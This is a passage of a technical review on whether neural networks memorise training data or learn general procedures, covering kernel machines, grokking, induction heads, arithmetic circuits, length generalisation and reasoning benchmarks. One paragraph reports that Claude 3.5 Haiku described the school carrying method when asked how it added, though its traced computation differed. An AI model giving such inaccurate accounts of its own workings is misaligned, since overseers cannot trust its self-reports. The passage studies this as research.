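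Domingos concludes that deep networks essentially memorise their data and match queries against it, and that this helps explain why they become unreliable as a query moves away from the training examples. That would follow if the path kernel fell with distance, as a Gaussian does. But the path kernel compares gradients, and in Domingos's own example, the peaks of a sine wave are close in gradient space however far apart they are as inputs. For a linear model, the path kernel is proportional to the dot product, which does not fade with distance.

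### Fine-tuning language models

A fixed kernel is most plausible in fine-tuning, where the weights start from a trained model and may not need to move far. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 labelled examples per class. For each task they computed the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, fitted a kernel regression and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class:

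| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Logical relation (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Logical relation (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Question type (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues counted 12 of 14 tasks on which the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning. Similar accuracy does not show that fine-tuning works like a kernel machine, so they also measured the two conditions directly. Eight tasks passed, though the thresholds were generous. For instance, a linear approximation to the network had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On AG News, the kernel was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser did not behave like a kernel machine. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the best results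 there came from a learning rate too large for the approximation to hold.

How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. For sentiment, the prompt added "It was" and a blank, which the model could fill with "great" or "terrible". Without such a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was otherwise only 3 points. According to the paper's theory, a good prompt turns the task into one the model can already nearly do, so the weights hardly need to change. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gives the model no hint that it should classify questions.

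Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep fine-tuning close to a fixed kernel by penalising movement away from the pretrained weights. They used the same RoBERTa model but trained only small additions to its weight matrices. On SST-2, the strongest penalty reduced the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linear approximation from 2.79 to 1.71, but also lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weak penalties widened the gap, to as much as 3.40. A penalty can therefore bring fine-tuning closer to kernel behaviour, but it does not always do so.

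A looser kernel description may fit larger models better. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's tangent kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its directional structure remains stable. If so, fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the model already has. There is no comparable evidence for a fixed kernel during pretraining, which has to create those features.

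### Which training examples drive an answer

Influence functions measure the effect of individual training examples without assuming a fixed kernel throughout training. They estimate how the loss on a query z′ would change if someone removed one example z from the training set and retrained the model:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

L is the loss and H is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that removing z should raise the loss on z′. Without H, the score would be a dot product of gradients, much like the tangent kernel.

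We can test the estimate by fitting a line through the origin to the three examples of the small case, with the answer at x = 1 changed from 2 to 3. The fitted slope is 2.5 and the prediction at x = 3 is 7.5. Retraining without the changed example gives a slope of 2 and a prediction of 6. The influence calculation gives 6.75, half the true change, because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and the removed example, one of only three, contributes much of that curvature. With the original answer of 2, the line would fit all three examples perfectly, so each would have an influence of zero. Removing any one of them would leave the line unchanged, although removing all three would change it.

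The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss with upward curvature in every direction, which is rarely true for neural networks. The Hessian of a language model is too large to invert exactly, but approximations make the method usable. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites its application to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether ranking training examples by influence finds the right ones. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained further models on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. Comparing the models identified test items that a model got right only if it had seen those sentences. For each such item, they ranked training sentences by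 how much more they influenced the correct sentence than a minimally different wrong one.

With the best approximation for each target, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the target pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars". The share was at most 51% for two other patterns, at most 35% for facts, and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found every time. When the models had learned facts from Wikipedia, two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, for example Paris without France.

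Many of the sentences that lacked the target pattern were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct, because both require a pronoun that matches "boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested whether such sentences matter by removing the most influential sentences that lacked the target pattern. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, this lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

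The networks therefore do more than match sentences that share the exact construction. But influence scores can't establish whether a network has learned a rule, because the fitted line in the small case is a rule and still has influential examples.

### A general rule without feature learning

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, study a model that is a kernel machine by construction. They use the task of Raventós and colleagues, in which every training prompt comes from a fixed list of weight vectors. The model treats a whole prompt, including the query input, as one long vector z and predicts

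$$\hat{f}(z) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, K(z, z_j)$$

where the zⱼ are training prompts and training fits only the coefficients αⱼ. The kernel is fixed in advance. There is no attention, and the model cannot learn a better way to compare prompts.

Such a model can do more than recall training prompts similar to the new one. Many kernels, including the Gaussian on vectors of similar length, behave like a sum of powers of z · z′. The third power multiplies every product of three numbers from one prompt by the corresponding product from the other. The model can therefore build any polynomial of degree three in the numbers of the new prompt by combining many training prompts with positive and negative coefficients. Kernel regression learns low-degree polynomials first, because the kernel gives them more weight, and needs more data for each higher degree.

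The function that minimises training error is the average over remembered tasks, so the model learns this function one degree at a time. Up to degree three, Turnbull and Simon find that it is approximately

$$\hat{f}(z) \approx \mu \cdot x + \frac{d}{L+d+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i - \frac{L}{d}\,\mu\Big) \cdot x$$

where x is the query input, μ the mean of the training tasks, L the number of examples and d the number of dimensions, for inputs with variance 1/d in each direction. If μ is zero, only a multiple of Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) is left. That is one step of gradient descent from zero, the computation that von Oswald and colleagues built into a linear attention layer. It works for tasks on the list and tasks that are not.

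A small example shows why part of a memorising solution can be more general than the whole. Suppose the training tasks are only the slopes −1 and 1, equally common, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 in every prompt and noise of variance 0.25 on the answers. Let s be the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. The weighted average of the two remembered slopes is tanh(4s), an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. The estimate proportional to s that comes closest to this curve on the training prompts is s/2.25, which is the ridge regression estimate.

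For the prompt from y = 2x, the correct value at x = 3 is 6. The full memorising solution again predicts 3, and the simpler estimate again predicts 5.33. The simpler estimate is less accurate on the training slopes. It does better on a new slope because it cannot represent the limits at −1 and 1.

This works because the best low-degree approximation depends mainly on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, while the higher-degree parts depend on higher-order statistics called cumulants. Third-order cumulants measure asymmetry, and fourth-order cumulants, or kurtosis, measure how the tails differ from those of a Gaussian. For a Gaussian, all cumulants beyond the second order are zero, so ridge regression, which is optimal for Gaussian tasks, does not use them. For a finite list of tasks, they are nonzero and encode what is particular to that list.

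### Three phases

The theory predicts three phases as the number of training prompts grows. The model first applies the mean training task to every query, regardless of the examples in the prompt. It then learns the degree-three part and can solve new tasks. Finally, it learns the higher-degree parts, which bias its estimates towards the training tasks.

Turnbull and Simon observed all three in a random-features network. This is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so it approximates kernel regression but can process far more prompts. With eight training tasks in four dimensions and five examples per prompt, its error on new tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million prompts, as it learned the degree-three part, and rose again after roughly ten million.

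On this account, a network that generalises has underfitted the memorising solution, and the fading of in-context learning that Singh and colleagues found can occur without competition between circuits. The kernel result does not show whether the separate circuits that Gibson and colleagues found cause the fading in transformers.

The degree-three rule only approximates ridge regression. When μ is zero, it recovers on average a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true weight vector, or 64% with 16 examples in eight dimensions and 96% with 96 examples in three. Because it is a single gradient step, it also does not correct for correlated inputs within a prompt.

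The claim of "no feature learning" also needs qualifying. The theory covers a broad class of kernels, but most of the experiments used a kernel designed for this problem so that they needed less data. Its predictions are always proportional to the query input. This kernel does not adapt during training, but its designers built it already knowing which terms the solution needed.

### Four tasks are enough

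If the mean and covariance of the training tasks determine the general rule, a few tasks should be enough to produce it. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four tasks in three dimensions, adjusted to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. These conditions force the four task vectors to point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each prompt had 96 examples.

A random-features network began to learn the degree-three rule after about a million prompts and went on to solve new tasks almost perfectly. After nearly a billion prompts, it had not started to memorise the four tasks, though the theory predicts that it eventually would. Although this was a single run, it shows that a network can generalise from far fewer tasks than the roughly 16,000 to 32,000 at which Raventós and colleagues located their threshold. Random lists of tasks usually need to be longer, partly because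 a short random list has unequal variances and large higher-order cumulants.

### Removing fourth-order statistics from transformer training

Transformers do learn features, but if they too memorise through higher-order cumulants, the theory predicts that removing those cumulants will delay memorisation even when the number of tasks stays the same.

Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with 16 noisy examples per prompt. Every list had a mean of zero and equal variance in all directions. One list was drawn from a Gaussian. In two others, they paired each task with its negative, which removes all odd-order cumulants, and then optimised the tasks to reduce the fourth-order cumulants.

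| Training tasks | Size of third-order cumulants | Size of fourth-order cumulants | Result over 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian draws | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Memorised earliest |
| Opposite pairs, fourth order reduced | 0 | 2.4 | Memorised later |
| Opposite pairs, fourth order removed | 0 | At most 0.002 | Kept the general rule |

All three transformers first approached ridge regression. The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because both lists contain opposite pairs and differ mainly in their fourth-order cumulants. The first row also differs from the others in its third-order cumulants, and the optimisation reduced sixth-order cumulants in both paired lists too. The transformers took longer to memorise lists of opposite pairs, even though such lists are in one sense less diverse, since 128 vectors determine all 256 tasks.

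Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. Their experiment supports this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, within about 19 million training prompts. They did not test nonlinear tasks or text, for which the corresponding statistics are unclear.

### When the measure of similarity has to be learned

A standard fixed kernel is not enough to learn every rule. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole et al., 2024) studies modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Modulo 61, for example, 58 + 5 is 2. The model is trained on some of the possible pairs and their answers, and has to predict the answers for the rest. Each number is encoded as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere, so 58 is no more similar to 57 than to 3.

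A training pair that shares one number with the query, as 58 + 9 does with 58 + 5, must have a different answer. The training examples most similar to a query in the ordinary sense therefore always have the wrong answer for it. A standard kernel machine fitted the training pairs perfectly but had almost zero accuracy on the other pairs.

Mallinar and colleagues then let the kernel change. Their method fits a kernel machine, measures how sensitive its predictions are to each combination of inputs, rescales the inputs so that the more influential combinations count for more, and fits again. It uses no neural network or gradient descent. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for roughly the first eight rounds, then jumped to 100% within a few more. Training error was zero in every round, so it could not be used to detect the change.

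The matrix that rescales the inputs did change gradually before the jump. Its entry for each pair of numbers came to depend only on the pair's difference or sum, modulo 61. For multiplication and division, the same pattern appeared once the numbers were reordered. The task appears to require this pattern, because an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine generalised well when Mallinar and colleagues gave it inputs transformed by a random matrix that had it. Two-layer neural networks developed the pattern on their own, and learned much faster when they were given it at the start.

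With suitable matrices of this kind, a kernel machine computes exactly the Fourier-based procedure found in neural networks trained on modular arithmetic. Mallinar and colleagues prove this for a model trained on every possible pair, with a separate matrix for each answer. Their proof shows that the two methods agree on all inputs, including vectors of arbitrary real numbers that never occur in training, but it does not cover learning from a fraction of the pairs.

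### A rule over the prompt inside a kernel machine

A model can therefore be a kernel machine over its training data and also apply a general rule to the examples in a new prompt. In Turnbull and Simon's model, each prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to stored prompts. During the second phase, the same function is approximately a gradient step on the new prompt's examples. The stored prompts determine the rule's coefficients, but the rule applies to tasks that none of them contained.

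How far the rule extends depends on the kernel. The one in most of their experiments is

$$K(z, z') = \left(e^{-\lVert c - c' \rVert^2 / 2h^2} + e^{-\lVert c + c' \rVert^2 / 2h^2}\right)\, x \cdot x'$$

where c contains the examples in a prompt, x is its query input and h is the bandwidth. Doubling the query doubles the prediction, however far the query already is from the examples. But if the answers in the prompt become very large, c moves far from every training prompt, both exponentials approach zero, and so does the prediction. The model would then fail the label-scale test that defeated Naim and colleagues' transformers, even though it handles new tasks and distant queries. With a purely polynomial kernel, the prediction would not fade in this way.

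In these models, we can determine such limits from the kernel before training. But a transformer's kernel changes as it learns, so we must test the trained network on shifted prompts or examine its internal computation to find the limits of its rule.

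## Algorithms and heuristics in arithmetic, sequence tasks and language models

Researchers have worked out what a trained transformer computes for only a few tasks. One is modular addition, which a kernel machine can also learn once its measure of similarity adapts. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. As in the kernel-machine experiments, the encoding of the numbers contained no information about their order.

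The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes over the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

### Adding by rotation

The trained network represents each number n as an angle nw, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The wrap-around at 113 needs no separate step, because 113w is exactly k full turns and full turns leave the angle's position on the circle unchanged.

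The network's first step is to look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which its embedding stores for the inputs a and b. Its attention and feed-forward layers then combine them into the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the output layer gives every possible answer c a score of

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

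which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does this for five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The table shows why it needs more than one, assuming that all five count equally.

| k | Right answer | Answer off by 1 | Answer off by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
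| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the right one, because eight steps nearly complete a full turn. The other waves give that answer differing scores, and only the right answer gets the full score from all five.

Nanda and colleagues found evidence in the network's weights as well as its outputs. The matrix that converts neuron activity into scores is almost entirely made up of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the network's scores with a fitted sum of the five cosines, the loss on unseen pairs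 fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

They also found that the circuit formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when the penalty on large weights removed what remained of the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly models training on this task with two families of circuits, one that generalises and one that memorises, and hypothesises that only these matter for the loss. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds the trigonometric solution in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

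This circuit counts as a learned algorithm because one formula gives the right answer for pairs outside the training data. But its last step is a similarity comparison. The network scores each candidate answer c by the dot product between the computed angle and a stored angle for c, so the answer with the nearest stored angle scores highest.

The algorithm also has a narrow range. Every number in the test set had appeared in training, and only the pairings were new. The network has no vector for 113 or 200, and its angles work for only one modulus. We therefore can't infer from its success that a transformer would extend a procedure to larger numbers.

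### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a prompt contains the made-up name "Zorb Plim" and later the word "Zorb", the head predicts "Plim". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer transformers that had attention but no feed-forward layers.

The mechanism needs two layers. In the first, a head copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position of "Plim" also records "Zorb". In the second, the induction head at the final "Zorb" attends mostly to "Plim", because that position records "Zorb" as the previous token, and copies "Plim" to the output. The head matches whatever token is current, so the mechanism works on names that never appeared in training.

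This is exactly a kernel smoother over the prompt. Each token is an answer yᵢ, the token before it is the input xᵢ, and the kernel is 1 if xᵢ matches the current token and 0 otherwise. If the current token is "Zorb", and "Zorb" occurred three times earlier, followed twice by "Plim" and once by "Dax", each occurrence gets a weight of one third, so "Plim" gets a probability of 2/3. Gibson and colleagues' transformers used the same computation to count transitions in Markov chains.

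An induction head is also an algorithm, in the sense of a procedure that works for any tokens and almost any arrangement of them. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), by Zhou and colleagues, writes it as a short program in a simple programming language. For induction heads, then, the algorithm is smoothing, and it has a smoother's limits. The head can continue a sequence such as 2, 4, 6 only if that sequence has already occurred in the prompt.

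### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, without separate training on arithmetic, and the mechanism they learn seems messier than the circuit for modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They located the components involved by replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measuring the effect on the answer.

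In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. Each operation needs only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within some interval.

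Neurons of this kind can produce 158 in combination, though none can alone. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results that end in 8, and a third raises those of results from 155 to 165. Each neuron also raises the scores of many wrong answers, but only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a combination a "bag of heuristics".

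They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic from a list they had compiled by inspection. Then they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy, which had been 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic should apply, and by less on other problems. This is good evidence that the model uses the heuristics, though a 60% overlap with the expected pattern was enough for a neuron to count as a match, and the list contains only patterns that people recognised.

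Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia's published training checkpoints and found that the heuristics developed gradually from the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, or that a general circuit later took over, as happens in grokking.

The modular circuit and a bag of heuristics both sum many partial contributions, so summing alone does not distinguish an algorithm from heuristics. A single cosine with k = 14 does little to identify the answer, and neither does a single neuron that favours numbers from 150 to 180. But each cosine follows the same formula for every input, so the sum is always right. The neurons in Llama3-8B apply less evenly, and some that respond to even numbers miss particular even numbers. The model's wrong answers came from weak support for the correct number, even though the problems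 it got wrong had more relevant heuristics than those it got right.

By contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark find in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that language models represent a number as a point on a helix. The helix has a straight part that grows with the number and circular parts that repeat at intervals such as ten. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b from those for a and b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, after the modular addition circuit. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters described the model's activity better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. They also report evidence of the same method in two other models.

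Both groups studied GPT-J, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement. Their accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. A neuron that takes input from the circular part of a helix would respond to every tenth number, and one that takes input from the straight part would respond to a range. Nikankin and colleagues classified these same patterns as heuristics. If so, the model represents the sum in a regular way but converts it into an answer irregularly. One could test this by setting the helix to each possible sum in turn and checking for which sums the later layers produce the correct answer.

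A similar division appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the result, while another gets the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, as if from a memorised table. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, so a model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of which procedure it used.

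None of these studies settles how language models add in general. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to about 1,000, which Llama3-8B reads as single tokens, and they point out that a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas current models can write out intermediate steps.

### Which procedures extend to longer inputs

A network that has learned a general procedure for sequences should still work on sequences longer than those in training. This ability, called length generalisation, is a useful test because a long sequence cannot closely match any stored short one as a whole.

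Transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks and fail on others that look no harder. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can easily do. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a sequence without repeated tokens all have such programs and generalise well. Addition, parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) and copying with repeated tokens have no known program of this kind and are hard.

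The explanation applies differently to copying sequences with and without repeated tokens. Without repeats, an induction head can find the last written token in the original sequence and read the token that follows it. If the sequence is A B A C and the last written token is A, the head finds two matches, and averaging over them gives B and C equal weight. To choose between them, the head would need to keep track of its position, which is harder at unfamiliar lengths.

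Parity is difficult because attention averages. A head that attends equally to n digits computes the fraction that are 1s, and changing one digit moves this fraction by only 1/n. Each such change flips the correct answer, so the network has to detect smaller differences as the sequence grows. A majority vote depends on the same fraction, but the answer changes only near one half, so it is much easier.

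Zhou and colleagues used their conjecture to choose formats for parity and addition that a short program can handle, and transformers trained from scratch on these formats generalised strongly on both tasks. This makes the conjecture more convincing than if it had only been fitted to known results. It also means that a transformer that fails on a task in its usual format may still be able to learn it in another.

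*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2024) turns the idea into a theorem. It uses a related language, C-RASP, whose basic operation is counting, and proves that under an idealised model of training, a transformer will generalise to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve. A C-RASP program needs information about position to check whether a string of a's has even length, so the theorem covers this task only for transformers with suitable position codes. In the paper's experiments on simple formal languages, transformers' successes and failures also matched what C-RASP can express.

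The "idealised" condition is important. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, which eventually converge on the same algorithm. It does not cover a particular network trained up to length 50. The paper also describes an extension, C\*-RASP, for tasks whose set of symbols grows with the input.

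*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no general method can compute how long training inputs must be for every C-RASP task, but proves that one exists for restricted versions of the language. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program that solves the task, which could explain why transformers often fail on tasks that they should eventually learn. When inputs can be recorded in compressed form, with long repetitions written as powers, the requirement is polynomial instead.

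Transformers also lack loops, since each input passes through a fixed number of layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* removes that limit by applying the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. This improved generalisation to longer addition, parity and copying problems, so fixed depth is at least part of the reason ordinary transformers fail on them.

These theories support the learned-algorithm account better than most of the regression results do. They predict success on new inputs from the structure of the task, regardless of how closely those inputs resemble training examples. But passing a length test doesn't identify the algorithm a network uses, and a network that fails may still have learned an algorithm for the lengths it trained on. The theories also concern networks trained on one task at a time, so they are of little help in understanding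 procedures that a language model learns from text.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues showed in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models trained on a fact in one order, "A is B", generally fail to recall it in the other, "B is A", although a very simple rule links the two. They used invented people, each with a name and a description, so the models could not already know the answers.

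The table gives results for the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters. The first two columns of figures come from a single fine-tuning run on an enlarged dataset, and the last column comes from prompts that contained the fact.

| Order of the fact | Fine-tuned, same order | Fine-tuned, reversed | In the prompt, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 9.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
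| Description, then name | 99.9% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

Larger GPT-3 models, up to 175 billion parameters, scored 100% in both directions when the facts were in the prompt. The comparison with fine-tuning is not quite even, because those prompts also included three correct demonstrations. The fine-tuned scores count only exact matches, and a whole description is difficult to reproduce exactly. The fine-tuned model did so only 9.8% of the time even in the order it had trained on, so its score of zero on descriptions in the reverse order is less striking than it looks. Its failure to produce a short name from a description is harder to explain this way.

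The training-level kernel offers one explanation. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but it makes A more likely after B only to the extent that the two predictions depend on the same weights, and the results suggest that they share very little. When the fact is in the prompt, the question comes after both A and B, so attention can match the description in the question to the one in the fact and retrieve the name beside it. The model's flexibility with facts in the prompt may therefore also come from similarity lookup, with both halves of the fact available to search.

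Training methods can reduce the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. These models did much better on reversed questions. The researchers note that more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order however large the dataset.

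Even when models can reverse a fact, they may not have learned that facts are reversible. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that let a model use context from both directions. Models could reverse "A is B" only when training explicitly required them to predict A as well as B. There was little evidence that the networks stored a single fact that could be read either way, and the forward and reverse versions looked more like separate entries. This evidence comes from distances between internal vectors and from linear probes, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive.

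Lampinen and colleagues, who saw the same contrast in Gemini, also found that fine-tuning generalised better when they added inferences that a model had drawn with the facts in its prompt. The flexibility available at the prompt level can thus be transferred to the weights, but it has to become training data first. (Fine-tuning that changes a model's conduct can spread much more widely than a single fact does.)

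### Frontier models on unfamiliar games

Nobody has traced the circuits of the strongest current models in comparable detail, so the evidence about them comes mostly from their performance on new tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces turn-based games without instructions, in which players have to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. People could solve all of the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

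By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% and 99.9% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

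A model that could only repeat what had worked in similar-looking situations would be unlikely to play this efficiently, since each game has its own rules and the levels get more complex. The notes GPT-6 Astra kept while playing are more informative than its score. ARC Prize describes them as compact symbolic models of the game, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules as logical statements and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

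If those notes guide the model's play, at least part of the algorithm is in the text it writes, and each forward pass may only have to carry out a small step. The large effect of the setup is consistent with this explanation. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and condensing long histories tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to its weights.

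*Schema* (2026) gives more direct evidence that explicit rules help. It has a model write programs that describe the game it is playing. On one level of the game, the model took 279 actions with these programs and 1,219 with notes in ordinary prose. With prose notes, it kept returning to the same rules, while the program worked through the possible arrangements systematically.

None of this shows what happens inside a forward pass. A model could write a correct rule by adapting rules from many similar games in its training data, which would be smoothing over remembered tasks, or by using some more general method of inference. Marcus (2026), a long-standing advocate of symbolic world models, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but pointed out that it is unknown how robust the ability is or how the system works. Changing one rule in the model's notes and checking whether its moves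 change to match would at least show whether it relies on the notes.

### Consistency on easy questions

A correct algorithm should give the right answer every time, on every version of a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule for editing text. The questions come in 136 families of four that share the same logic but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model got every question six times.

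The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they got all 16 answers right, with four tries at each of four versions, for 86% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on single tries but 63% on the stricter measure.

Some drop is inevitable when one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole family. If every answer had the same 3% chance of being wrong, only about 60% of families would pass. In fact 86% passed, so the errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got wrong on only some tries.

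The errors were much less concentrated within families. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one problem question, and the models answered the other three correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the ability but do not apply it reliably. The pattern also resembles what a method that depends on surface details would produce. But different companies' models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, probably because some feature of the question made it harder, not because of an accidental gap in one model's training data.

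Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. These errors are weak evidence about reasoning, because a model that misreads a picture will answer wrongly even if it then applies a correct procedure. On text-only families, the nine best models achieved full consistency 83% to 97% of the time.

The more relevant errors are the roughly 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. If a model retrieves answers by similarity, we would expect it to answer a modified riddle with the textbook solution. The questions were selected because some model had failed on them, so this percentage does not measure how often models make such errors in ordinary use.

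Extra reasoning helped most on tasks with a definite procedure. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at low effort instead of high, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic task families, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Written reasoning lets a model repeat a step as often as a problem requires, much as looping does for a small transformer, but the model may not use the result. Of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by smaller models, 42 had the correct result in the working but a different final answer.

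People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try without tools, below the best models' scores on the full set. Kelly and colleagues did not test people repeatedly or on the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. People who know how to count also miscount, so a model that occasionally answers wrong may still have learned the right procedure.

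## Learned goals in agents trained by reinforcement

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can fail by acting incompetently or by acting competently towards the wrong outcome. Most experiments on the second kind of failure use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

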